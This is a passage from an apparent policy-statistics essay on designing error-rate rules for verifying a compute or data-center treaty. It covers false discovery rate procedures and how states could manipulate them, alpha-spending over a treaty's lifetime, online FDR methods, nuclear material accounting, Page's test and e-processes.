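Singling out one country's alarms also breaks the formal guarantee. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, credit a 2001 paper by Finner and Roters with showing that the false discovery rate can exceed its limit in a subset of the alarms. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, give a small example in which keeping only the most specific findings doubles the false share from one-sixth to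 one-third. *Tree-based differential testing using inferential uncertainty for RNA-seq* compared several real genetics tools and found too many false results among the findings that only one tool had made. Family-wise control avoids this problem because if a whole list probably contains no false alarms, any part of it probably contains none either.

Goeman and Solari's method lets inspectors pick any set of sites after seeing the data and gives an upper limit on how many of those sites are complying. The limits are correct for all possible sets at once with, say, 95% confidence. The method tests combinations of sites as well as single ones. In their example with three hypotheses, neither the second nor the third can be rejected alone, but testing both together shows that at least one is false. Similarly, inspectors might be able to show that a country was cheating at at least one of two sites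 without being able to say which. This claim is weaker than a list of guilty sites, but it would hold even if the inspectors had picked the two sites after seeing the results.

### Adding checks that are sure to raise alarms

Because each alarm loosens the limit for the next, someone can lower the threshold for a doubtful site by adding checks that are sure to raise alarms. Suppose all 1,000 sites are complying, and an inspectorate adds 50 checks on known violations. The 50 alarms lower the typical threshold from 372 to 256 MWh. The procedure then raises about five false alarms a week at the original 1,000 sites instead of 0.12. The false discovery rate is still 9.5%, because the 50 real alarms count toward the total. If the inspectorate leaves the known violations out of its report, all the alarms it reports are false.

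A government that wanted to accuse a rival could do this without inventing any data, by putting old, settled breaches back on the list or counting one breach many times. 50 cabinets with missing chips, for example, could count as one failed check or as 50. A violator might also use the effect by committing many trivial breaches at its own sites to cause false alarms in other countries, then citing those alarms as proof that the system didn't work. This makes sense only if the penalties for the trivial breaches are light.

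Checks that are sure to pass tighten every limit. A country that registered 1,000 tiny, idle facilities would double N and halve every limit. The weekly chance of catching a lone 300 MWh job elsewhere would fall from 25% to 19%. Such checks also tighten the limit in Bonferroni's method, but alarms that are certain to occur don't loosen it.

The ordinary procedure never raises an alarm for a p-value above q. Some newer variants estimate how many null hypotheses are true and loosen the limits further when that number seems small. Simply Statistics (2015), a statistics blog, warns that such a variant lets someone make a weak result look as strong as they like by placing it among results with very low p-values. A treaty should use these variants only if nobody with an interest in the outcome can influence the list.

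Fixing the family of checks in advance stops an inspectorate from adding checks after it has seen the readings. The rule also has to define what counts as one check, or the parties could still split a breach into 50 pieces. But a fixed list can't stop a violator from arranging breaches at sites already on it. A procedure by Katsevich and colleagues divides the estimated number of false alarms by the number of alarms left after a filter, which must be fixed beforehand. If the agreement's filter removed all known breaches, the 50 extra alarms would no longer loosen the threshold.

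If inspectors ran the procedure separately in each country, alarms from a new breach would loosen only that country's threshold. But they must not give each country the full q. With 20 compliant countries and q at 10% in each, the chance of at least one false alarm somewhere would be 88% every week. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that separate control carries over to the combined list only if the families are large and none consists entirely of true hypotheses, as a compliant country's family would. Control can also fail in less extreme cases. When ekernf01 merged two lists, each controlled at 10%, about 16% of the combined list was false.

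The members could instead divide q among countries in proportion to their sites, so that a country with 100 of the 1,000 sites would get 1%. For the country that cheats at all 100 of its sites, the detection rate would be 71%, compared with 72% for the undivided list. False alarms in the other countries would fall from about seven a week to 0.1. In a country that fully complies, the false discovery rate equals the chance of any false alarm. Since the countries' shares add up to 10%, the chance of an alarm in at least one fully complying country in a given week is at most 10%, however much the others cheat. But cheating spread thinly among countries would be harder to detect. If 20 countries each had one violating site, the detection rate would be about 24% instead of 47%.

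None of this protects against false data, which has to be prevented by securing the meters. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) study an adversary who alters test scores just before the procedure runs. Under some conditions, changing a single score can push the expected share of false alarms far above the promised limit, though the effect is small when there are already many alarms. A treaty would usually have few alarms, so the procedure would be at its most vulnerable.

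### Choosing sites for inquiry, or making accusations

The argument for using the procedure to open inquiries is that it limits the work wasted on false alarms. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals as possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the next stage of research. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) likewise recommends the false discovery rate for measuring the follow-up resources spent on false leads. Goeman and Solari add that exploratory research can tolerate some false positives because researchers expect to remove them in later tests. In treaty verification, inquiries serve as those later tests.

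*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014) applied the procedure to exam cheating with a 1% limit and found a high proportion of rooms in which more than 60% of the students were suspected of cheating. Cheating was common in these exams, so the procedure had many real violations to find. Its guarantee also assumed that the tests on honest students were independent, which might not hold for students in the same room.

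The procedure doesn't change the order of the p-values, only how far down the list inspectors go. An inspectorate with a fixed budget could do without it, starting from the top and stopping when time ran out. The procedure is useful when violations might suddenly become common, because it then recommends more inquiries. In the example agreement, it would be reasonable to run the procedure separately for each country, dividing q in proportion to the number of sites, and to review the system whenever inquiries far exceeded the 20 a year expected from false alarms. The need to protect operators' secrets remains a reason for caution, however many real violations inspectors find elsewhere.

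The case for using the false discovery rate in accusations is weaker, but *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* defends its use in a comparable field, trials of several treatments, where the decisions are formal. The paper argues that researchers already don't correct for multiple testing across separate trials, and that the false discovery rate becomes more lenient when many of the treatments work. By analogy, when treaty violations are widespread, avoiding a single false accusation does not justify letting most violators escape.

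A falsely accused country gains nothing from correct accusations against others. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) recommends family-wise control when errors are intolerable, as false accusations are, and when most of the hypotheses are likely to be true.

Another objection concerns fairness. The biostatistician V. T. Farewell raised it about Benjamini and Hochberg's own example, a reanalysis of a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons, including one of deaths. The p-value for deaths was 0.0095, above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033, so that method left the difference in deaths unproven. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure accepted the difference because the p-value was the fourth smallest and the limit at that rank was 0.013. Farewell asked whether a conclusion about something as important as deaths should depend on the results for other outcomes.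 Countries could raise the same objection to this procedure as to Holm's.

The procedure's main strength, finding more violations once it has found some, also helps little with accusations, because a single reliable alarm is enough to accuse a country. Suppose a country hides a 300 MWh job at each of its 100 sites, and inspectors use the strict accusation threshold of 521 MWh. They would detect only 1.4% of the jobs in a week, but if the errors are independent, they would have a 74% chance of detecting at least one.

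## Spreading an error allowance over a treaty's lifetime

The accusation threshold of 521 MWh comes from dividing a 5% chance of error equally among 520,000 checks, so inspectors have to know the number of checks before they make the first one. That number is harder to predict in real agreements, because members may build more data centers, call extra reviews during a crisis or extend the treaty, and some treaties have no end date. The parties then need a rule for how much of the 5% inspectors may use in each period. Such rules, known as alpha-spending, divide a total permitted error probability among successive tests so that the parts never add up to more than the total.

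The right rule depends on whether inspectors keep returning to one question or face a new one each time. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) draws this distinction. Whether a member left chips out of its first declaration is a single question, because the answer was fixed on the day of the declaration and each year's records and inspections add evidence about it. Whether a member is cheating this year is a new question every year, because a state that has complied for nine years may start cheating in the tenth.

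### Repeated looks at one question

Clinical researchers have studied the problem of repeated looks since the 1960s. A trial's monitoring board compares a drug with a placebo several times as results come in. If it ran an ordinary one-sided 5% test at each of five equally spaced looks, a useless drug would seem to work at least once about 13% of the time. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones.

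Pocock proposed in 1977 that the board use the same stricter threshold at every look. For five looks and a total error allowance of 5%, that threshold is 2.12 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for a single test. O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 a threshold that, in the same case, starts at 3.92 and falls to 1.75 by the last look. Both methods require the board to fix the number of looks in advance.

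A trial of the heart drug propranolol exposed the problem with that requirement. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, recount that the trial's board had planned seven meetings and used O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds. At the sixth meeting the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the meetings had been scheduled around the members' calendars rather than at equal steps in the number of deaths. They also asked what would have happened to the thresholds if the board had called an extra meeting. A treaty's governing body would face the same question whenever a crisis led it to meet early.

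*Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) introduced a method that fixes only a spending function, A(t), the total error probability that the board may have used once it has a share t of the planned evidence. The function rises from zero at the start to the full allowance, F, at the end. At each look, the board sets the threshold so that the chance of a first false alarm at that look equals the rise in A since the previous look. The first threshold can be read from the bell curve and the later ones need numerical integration, but none depends on when the board will meet next.

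Lan and DeMets suggested three functions. One approximates O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds:

A(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below a given point, and z is 1.96 when F is 5%. Another approximates Pocock's:

A(t) = F × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

The third, A(t) = F × t, spends the error evenly. The table shows the error spent by each of five looks, with the threshold in standard deviations in brackets.

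| Share of evidence collected | O'Brien-Fleming type | Even spending | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% (4.23) | 1% (2.33) | 1.5% (2.18) |
| 40% | 0.19% (2.89) | 2% (2.22) | 2.6% (2.14) |
| 60% | 1.1% (2.30) | 3% (2.12) | 3.5% (2.11) |
| 80% | 2.8% (1.96) | 4% (2.03) | 4.3% (2.09) |
| 100% | 5% (1.74) | 5% (1.96) | 5% (2.07) |

Suppose inspectors still have doubts about a data center after an inquiry, so they add up its unexplained electricity use for 50 weeks and review the total every ten weeks. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly ordering a closer inspection. If the site is hiding a steady 50 MWh job, which the weekly check would almost always miss, the running total has a 27% chance of crossing a Pocock-type threshold at the first review and a 0.4% chance of crossing an O'Brien-Fleming type. By the last review, the chance that it has crossed is 93% for the Pocock type and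 96% for the O'Brien-Fleming type. An inspectorate that fears a quick training run would choose the Pocock type, and one that is mainly worried about an early false alarm would choose the O'Brien-Fleming type.

The O'Brien-Fleming type starts with a threshold of 4.23 standard deviations, where nobody can be sure that real errors still follow a bell curve. Lan and DeMets suggest capping the threshold at 3.5. The cap raises the second threshold only from 2.89 to 2.91 and leaves the later ones the same to two decimal places.

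Members might try to abuse the flexibility by calling extra reviews whenever a rival's total came close to the threshold. DeMets and Lan report that this has little effect on the error rate with the usual spending functions, even if the board more than doubles the number of looks after seeing a strong trend. In the worst case other researchers could construct, deliberate abuse doubled the error rate. The parties could prevent most of this by requiring a spending function without sudden jumps.

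A more serious weakness for treaties is that the method works best when the violation has been going on from the start. Suppose the same site complies for 40 weeks and then runs a 100 MWh job for the last ten. A 5% test on those ten weeks alone would have a 94% chance of detecting the job. But in the 50-week total, the errors from the 40 compliant weeks obscure the job, and the O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function detects it only about 38% of the time. Spending functions therefore suit questions about the past, such as whether the first declaration was complete.

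### A new question every year

For the yearly question, the parties can give each year its own share of the allowance. If the treaty has no end date, they need an endless series of shares with a finite sum. The best-known series uses the fact that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. Year t then gets

α_t = 6F / (π²t²)

and all the shares, forever, add up to F. With F at 5%, year 1 gets about 3.0%, year 10 gets 0.03% and year 25 gets 0.005%. By Bonferroni's proof, the chance of ever making a false accusation is at most 5%, however long the treaty lasts and however the errors are related. Inspectors divide each year's share among the checks they make that year, so they never need to forecast how many data centers there will be.

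The drawback is that the series uses 61% of the allowance in the first year and 94% in the first ten. Robertson and colleagues note that under any such scheme the chance of detecting a given violation tends to zero over time. Suppose again that every alarm in the example agreement leads straight to an accusation, and that a site hides a 300 MWh job for a whole year. If weekly errors are independent, inspectors would have an 81% chance of detecting the job in year 1, 16% in year 10 and 7% in year 25. A state that knows the schedule would therefore do best to comply at first and cheat later.

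Large violations remain detectable because the threshold rises only from 486 MWh in year 1 to 601 MWh in year 25. A 500 MWh job that ran all year would almost certainly be caught in either year. A cheater who waits gains most on medium-sized jobs, and could run several of them.

A series that declines more slowly gives later years larger shares, but only up to a limit. If the shares never increase from one year to the next, each of the first t shares is at least as large as α_t, so t × α_t can't exceed F. With F = 5%, year 25 can therefore get at most 0.2%, the same share it would get if the 5% were divided equally over a fixed 25-year term. An open-ended schedule must reserve some of the 5% for later years, so year 25 always gets less than 0.2%.

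### Fixed terms, renewal and discounting

The parties can avoid losing the ability to detect violations in later years if they give up the promise to limit errors over all future time. One option is to set a fixed term and divide the allowance equally among its years. According to *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), a known upper limit on the number of tests likewise lets researchers spread the whole allowance over that number. Another option is to renew the full 5% every January. A third is to discount old errors, so that the allowance used in past years counts less over time.

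| Schedule | Chance of catching a 300 MWh job in year 1 | In year 10 | In year 25 | Chance of a false accusation within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless series, 5% in total | 81% | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Fixed 25-year term, 5% in total | 37% | 37% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% renewed every year | 87% | 87% | 87% | 72% |
| Discounted by 10% a year, 5% limit | 51% | 51% | 51% | 12% |

Each chance of detection is for a job that runs all year, and the last column assumes that errors in different years are independent.

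Yearly renewal is the easiest schedule to explain and gives the best detection, but it makes "5%" a misleading description of the risk, because the chance of at least one false accusation reaches 64% after twenty years. Governments that think of 5% as a small risk would probably be surprised by the first false accusation, although they should expect about one every twenty years.

Under discounting, the parties multiply the total already used by, for example, 0.9 each year, add the new year's share, and keep the result at or below 5%. Inspectors can then use a steady 0.5% a year indefinitely. A moving window, which permits at most 5% in any ten consecutive years, allows the same steady rate, but the two methods differ after a crisis. If inspectors start with nothing used and then use 4% in one tense year, the moving window leaves them only 1% for the next nine years, or about 0.11% a year.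 The yearly chance of catching the 300 MWh job drops to 29%, and everyone can see when this weak period will end. With discounting, inspectors could return to 0.5% a year immediately, but the undiscounted total for the ten years would be 8.5%.

No schedule can combine a steady chance of detection with a permanent limit on the total risk of a false accusation, because any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty. At 0.5% a year, the chance of a false accusation is 10% after 20 years and 22% after 50. For the example agreement, a fixed ten-year term with 0.5% a year seems the best choice. If the members extend the treaty, they can vote on whether to accept another 5% risk for the next decade. The risk over 20 years is then practically the same as with discounting, but the governments have explicitly agreed to it twice.

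Inquiries don't need such a schedule, because 20 false inquiries a year are no harder to bear in year 25 than in year 1.

### Earning allowance back

Inspectors can also avoid running out of allowance by gaining more whenever a test raises an alarm. *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) introduced this idea for tests that arrive one after another. Inspectors start with an allowance. If a test at level α_t raises no alarm, they lose α_t/(1 − α_t). If it raises an alarm, they gain q, the limit on the share of alarms that are false. As in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, each alarm allows more false ones. The method limits a slightly weaker quantity, the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms.

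LORD, from *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), controls the false discovery rate itself if the tests are independent. Robertson and colleagues describe an improved version, LORD++. Let w be the starting allowance, let γ₁, γ₂, … be fixed shares that add up to 1 and never increase, and let the alarms so far have come at times T₁, T₂ and so on. The next test has the level

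α_t = w × γ_t + (q − w) × γ_(t−T₁) + q × (γ_(t−T₂) + γ_(t−T₃) + …)

Each alarm adds to the error allowance, and the method spreads the added amount over later tests on the same schedule. This keeps the sum of all test levels so far, divided by the number of alarms, at or below q. The first alarm adds only q − w because the false discovery rate is calculated as if a list with no alarms had one. The divisor is therefore 1 both before and after the first alarm, and increases only from the second.

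Suppose a governing body runs one combined test a year, with q at 5%, w at 2.5% and the π² series for the shares. If there have been no alarms, the level in year 10 is 0.015%. A first alarm in year 9 raises it to 1.5%. If there is another alarm in year 10, the level in year 11 is 3.4%.

*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a method that saves allowance by deducting only for tests whose p-values are above a cutoff. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the method deducts twice the normal amount for a p-value above it and nothing for one below. A complying party's p-value falls on each side half the time, so the deductions are right on average. A violator's p-value is usually small, so tests on violators use almost none of the allowance. Foster and Stine's method is a special case in which the cutoff is the test level itself.

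These methods work very well where real effects are common. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 tests of how switching off individual genes affects mice. Alpha-spending found 795 effects, LORD++ found 8,517 and SAFFRON found 14,268. The results were much weaker in a prostate cancer trial with seven treatment comparisons, where LORD++ accepted none of the treatments, equal alpha-spending over 20 planned comparisons accepted one, and SAFFRON accepted two. After the seventh comparison, the significance level for the next treatment was only 0.02% under LORD++, compared with 0.25% under alpha-spending. Robertson and colleagues conclude that earning methods work best with more than 1,000 tests and may not be competitive when there are few tests and few real effects.

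The example agreement has many checks, but its members hope for almost no violations. With no alarms, LORD++ is alpha-spending with a smaller allowance, and its level shrinks in the same way. Statisticians call this alpha-death. The opposite problem is piggybacking, in which a run of real discoveries builds up so much allowance that the thresholds for later tests become too loose. One country's cheating would then loosen the thresholds for complying countries in the next year as well, whereas under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure it does so only in the same week. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) addressed both problems by discounting old alarms, and *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) adapted the idea to continuous monitoring. The 2021 paper's version of LORD avoids alpha-death as long as the discount is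 more than zero. The 2017 paper also let an analyst recover from alpha-death by pausing tests, but treaty members could hardly announce a year without checks.

Governments may also not consent to a test whose strictness depends on other countries' results. Robertson and colleagues expect drug companies in a shared trial to object if their own product faces a stricter test because of how other companies' products performed. Governments would have more reason to object to a looser test, as with Holm's procedure, because they could then be accused on weaker evidence.

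### Errors that persist

Alpha-spending is valid however the errors are related, but earning methods are not. Suppose a meter at a complying site develops a fault and reads too high for months. The first false alarm earns allowance, which loosens the threshold and makes another false alarm from the same meter more likely.

This matters more for some kinds of dependence than for others. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) proves that both methods keep their guarantee under a form of positive dependence confined to nearby tests. In the simulations that Robertson and colleagues review, LORD++ stayed within its error limit under several kinds of correlation. SAFFRON exceeded its limit in some cases where real effects were rare, and the excess could grow as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000. *e-GAI* (2025) comments that the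 independence or positive dependence these guarantees need is "rarely the case in practice".

*SCORE* (2026) reports a simulation in which each reading depended on the one before it and the limit on the false discovery rate was 5%. All 12 methods compared stayed within the limit when each test took the earlier readings into account. Control of the rate collapsed when the p-values were correct only on average, ignoring what the earlier readings implied. Inspectors could apply this by comparing each week's electricity use with a forecast based on the site's own past errors. But a hidden job that ran steadily for months would look just like a faulty meter, and the forecast would gradually include it.

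Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, build on a method called e-LOND that is valid under any dependence. It uses e-values and sets the level at

α_t = q × γ_t × (number of earlier alarms + 1)

This protection requires much stricter tests. In the example with one test a year and an alarm in year 9, the level in year 10 would be 0.06%, compared with 1.5% for LORD++. Xu and colleagues recover some of the lost sensitivity by carrying surplus evidence from past tests forward to later ones. On records of New York taxi demand, their method flagged 16 points within known unusual periods, while e-LOND flagged eight. Their method still starts from shrinking shares, so it would not prevent alpha-death in a treaty with decades of compliance.

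### Alarms that stay in dispute

In all of these methods, each alarm adds to the error allowance as soon as inspectors raise it, whether or not it is correct. This is mathematically sound, because the calculation already accounts for some alarms being false, but it is harder to defend to governments. Under such a rule, each of the twelve disputed charges that the White House made against the Soviet Union in 1987 would have let it use a looser standard for the next one.

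Removing alarms from the list later can also change the share that are false. If inquiries remove only false alarms, that share can't rise. But if a guilty state obstructs an inquiry until the inspectors give up, a real alarm drops off the list and the share rises.

Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, study tests whose true answers arrive later. One of their cases closely matches a treaty: the truth comes out only for alarms, and only after a delay. Their method estimates the false share as

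(total of the levels used, leaving out confirmed violations) / (number of alarms)

and keeps it within q. A test on a confirmed violator could not have produced a false alarm, so its charge comes back. Cleared and unresolved cases keep their full charge.

This does little to solve the problem of disputed alarms in a treaty with few violations. In the example with one test a year, the test in year 9 used 0.019%, and confirmation would return only that amount. The alarm itself had already added 2.5%, and the state's denials would not cancel that addition. Where alarms on real violators might be related to errors elsewhere, Lu and colleagues offer a "safe" variant that gives the reward only for alarms confirmed as false. This removes a troublesome dependence from the proof, but diplomats would struggle to explain to a falsely accused country why the mistake had increased the inspectors' error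 allowance.

A treaty could instead grant the reward only when an inquiry confirms a violation. Withholding a reward can only lower later levels, so the estimated share stays within q. Lu and colleagues' theorem covers any rule that keeps the share within this limit, under its usual conditions on the p-values. But the accused state could then stall the inquiry to keep the inspectors short of allowance. If unresolved alarms counted as confirmed after a deadline, inspectors would gain allowance by making charges that nobody could settle.

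Methods with decision deadlines are more useful for the decision itself. Robertson and colleagues describe a method from *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (2021) in which the analyst makes a preliminary decision at once and may revise it until a preset date. Xu and colleagues extend their donation method to this setting, and to one in which a test that raised no alarm can raise one later. An inspectorate could use such a method to keep a provisional list of sites for inquiry and finalize it at the end of each quarter.

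For accusations, it is safer to fix each year's share of the error allowance in advance. Next year's 0.5% then stays the same whether a dispute ends in a confession, an apology or a stalemate, so neither the inspectors nor the accused government can change the standard of evidence by how they handle the case.

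## Monitoring a running record

The weekly electricity check doesn't carry evidence over from one week to the next. A site that secretly uses an extra 100 MWh every week has a 0.9% chance of triggering an alarm in the hundredth week, the same as in the first, although the total excess has by then reached 10,000 MWh. Spending functions let inspectors combine evidence across weeks, but they are poor at detecting violations that start late in the record.

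Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone removes a large amount of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg, roughly what a state would need for one bomb.

### Material unaccounted for

Plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder can't count it piece by piece. They measure it and draw up a balance at the end of each period, which gives the material unaccounted for (MUF):

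MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a large plant, measurement errors alone can make the yearly balance vary a lot. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An error of 0.3% of that amount, which the paper calls reasonably small, gives the balance a standard deviation of 24 kg.

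Burr and colleagues describe the international goal as a 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year. That false alarm rate is looser than the 1% that the IAEA's glossary gives as an example. Even so, with a standard deviation of 24 kg, the alarm threshold is 1.65 standard deviations, or about 40 kg, and a loss would have to be about 79 kg to have a 95% chance of exceeding it. (The paper gives 92 kg, but 3.3 times 24 is 79.) A loss of 8 kg would raise an alarm 9% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. Burr and colleagues conclude that accounting alone is unlikely to meet the goal at large plants.

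Inspectors can also add up the balances. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring it cancels out in the sum. If staff underestimate the stock by 2 kg at the end of March, the March balance is 2 kg too high and the April balance 2 kg too low. Errors in receipts and shipments don't cancel, and a badly calibrated instrument adds the same error every time.

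Beedgen (1988), in *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA*, calculated the correlations between balances taken every five hours for four columns in a uranium processing test. Neighboring balances had a correlation of −0.07 because they shared a stock measurement, while balances further apart had a correlation of +0.28 because they shared calibration errors. Because of such correlations, most tests on a running record first subtract from each balance the value predicted from earlier ones, which leaves a series of independent errors.

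PROSA, a program written at the Karlsruhe nuclear research center in West Germany, applied several such tests. One compared the cumulative MUF with a threshold after every period. The example in Beedgen (1987), *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA*, has 23 periods. The program used simulation to set the thresholds so that the chance of any false alarm over all 23 was 5%. It ran three tests, each at this rate, so the chance that at least one raised a false alarm was between 5% and 15%.

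The cumulative test is the best possible test if a plant loses the same amount in every period, starting with the first. It performs worst when the entire loss occurs in the last period. Beedgen put its probability of detecting a loss of 30 kg of plutonium in period 23 at about 11%. A newer test, which estimated the pattern of losses from the balances, raised an alarm in one simulation of the same loss.

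The choice of test can also determine whether an innocent plant faces an inquiry. Three of the tests raised no alarm on the uranium columns over 19 periods, but a fourth raised one in period 8. That alarm disappeared after Beedgen averaged the stock readings over five hours and corrected measurement errors in one column.

### Page's test

A test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 deals with late losses by discarding evidence of compliance. Let y be the latest balance, in standard deviations and adjusted to be independent of the earlier ones. The test keeps a sum S, which starts at zero and follows the rule

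S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + y_t − k)

The test raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes S drift downward at a complying plant, and the floor at zero keeps it from becoming negative. The test works best against a loss that shifts the balance by 2k, so the usual choice of k, 0.5 standard deviations, suits a loss of one standard deviation per period.

Here are six invented monthly balances with k = 0.5 and h = 3.7:

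| Balance | y | y − k | Page's sum S | Plain running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 (alarm) | 5.4 |

With bell-curve errors, this test raises a false alarm about once every 20 years. A test of each month separately would need a threshold of 2.6 to have the same false alarm rate, so none of these six balances would have raised an alarm. The plain total also rises here, but it would be much less useful later. After 100 balances at a complying plant, the total has a standard deviation of 10, so a new loss of 5 would be hard to notice, whereas Page's sum would still be close to zero before the loss.

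*Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) compared yearly tests with more frequent ones over one-year and two-year periods. Burr and colleagues give detection figures for a similar comparison, between a yearly test with a 5% false-alarm probability and a version of Page's test that raises a false alarm once every 20 years on average. They express losses in standard deviations of the yearly balance.

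| Loss | One test a year | Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3, all in one balance period | 95% | 99% |
| 3.3, spread over months 7 to 18 | 75% | 79% |
| 1.65, all in one balance period | 50% | 96% |

The second loss is timed so that half of it falls in each of two years. Each half is 1.65 standard deviations, exactly the yearly threshold, so each yearly test has a 50% chance of missing it and both miss it 25% of the time. Page's test does not divide the record by year, so this timing does not help to hide a loss from it. Its largest advantage is for the small, sudden loss in the last row, which a yearly balance mixes with eleven months of irrelevant measurement error.

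However, if the plant's operator chooses the pattern of losses that each test is worst at detecting, a single test of the total at the end of the period detects more than any sequential test. Burr and colleagues therefore recommend running both and dividing the 5% between them. In one simulation, the combination had an 88% probability of detecting the loss over months 7 to 18. It is unclear whether this improves on Page's test alone, because the paper gives 79% for Page's test in one passage and 89% in another.

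### Average run length

The 20-year figure is an average run length, the expected time until a monitoring rule raises a false alarm at a complying site. It is easy to mistake for a guarantee about the site's whole lifetime.

Suppose that inspectors monitor each site in the example agreement with a rule whose average run length is 10,000 weeks, so that a complying site would go 192 years on average before a false alarm. With 1,000 complying sites, there would be a false alarm every ten weeks on average, or about five a year and 52 over the ten years. A single site would have a 5% chance of a false alarm within ten years and a 63% chance within 192, if the waiting times follow the usual pattern for rare events. With any finite average run length, a false alarm is certain eventually.

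A rule can also have a long average run length and still raise many false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm in the first week at half of all complying sites and in week 19,999 at the other half has an average run length of 10,000 weeks, but it would produce 500 false alarms in the first week of the agreement. Ordinary monitoring rules don't behave like this, but a treaty that specified only an average run length would allow one that did. Negotiators should also ask for the probability of a false alarm within the first year and within the full term.

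The allowance of 20 false inquiries a year implies an average run length of 2,600 weeks per site, or 50 years. The weekly check meets it with a threshold of 336 MWh. Page's test meets it with k at 50 MWh and h at about 600 MWh. If weekly errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average time to an alarm after a steady hidden job begins is:

| Hidden job | Separate weekly checks | Page's test |
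|---|---|---|
| 50 MWh a week | 9 years | 1 year |
| 100 MWh a week | 110 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 300 MWh a week | 2.8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 500 MWh a week | 1.1 weeks | 2 weeks |

The running record is far better at finding small jobs but a little slower to find large ones. Inspectors could use both and split the allowance between them. However, if the energy formula set one site's expected use 50 MWh too low, Page's test would raise a false alarm there about once a year instead of once every 50 years.

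### Betting against compliance

An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues, which an average run length does not. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets every week that the site will look suspicious. As long as the party complies, the game is fair or unfavorable to the gambler. If the money grows very large, either the gambler has been extremely lucky or the party isn't complying.

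Suppose that a complying site's reading exceeds 128 MWh in at most 10% of weeks, whatever happened in earlier weeks. Inspectors multiply the money by 2.8 after such a reading and by 0.8 after any other. If the site complies, the average factor is at most

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to profit. A short run might look like this:

| Week | Reading above 128 MWh? | Factor | Money |
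|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.8 | 6.27 |
| 4 | No | 0.8 | 5.02 |
| 5 | Yes | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| 6 | Yes | 2.8 | 39.3 |

To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, inspectors set the alarm at 1/0.05, or 20, and this record reaches it in week 6. The guarantee comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as the money reaches 1/α. In a game that is at best fair, the average amount at the end is at most 1. The cases where the gambler reaches 1/α contribute at least (1/α) × P to that average, where P is the probability of reaching it. So (1/α) × P is at most 1, and P is at most α.

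The 5% limit on false alarms holds however often inspectors look and whenever they stop, even if a governing body calls extra reviews or extends the agreement by decades. Unlike a spending function, an e-process doesn't need a planned total amount of evidence. The readings don't have to follow a bell curve either. The argument assumes only that each reading at a complying site has at most a 10% chance of exceeding 128 MWh, given everything known beforehand.

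### Violations that start late

The lifetime promise makes late violations harder to detect. With the bets above, a site running a hidden 100 MWh job exceeds 128 MWh in 39% of weeks, and the money typically grows by 30% a week. If the job starts in week 1, the money reaches 20 after about 11 weeks. But at a complying site the money typically shrinks by 9% a week, so after nine years of compliance it would be around 10^-20. A hidden job that started then would typically run for 185 weeks before it raised an alarm.

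Inspectors can avoid much of this delay by dividing the money among possible starting dates. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, give an example in which half is available for betting from the first observation, a sixth from the second, a twelfth from the third, and in general 1/(j(j + 1)) from observation j. These shares add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds. Each share stays untouched until its date, so a long period of compliance can't use up the later ones. But the late shares are small. The share for week 469, the first week of year 10, is about 1/220,000 and would take about 58 weeks to grow to 20.

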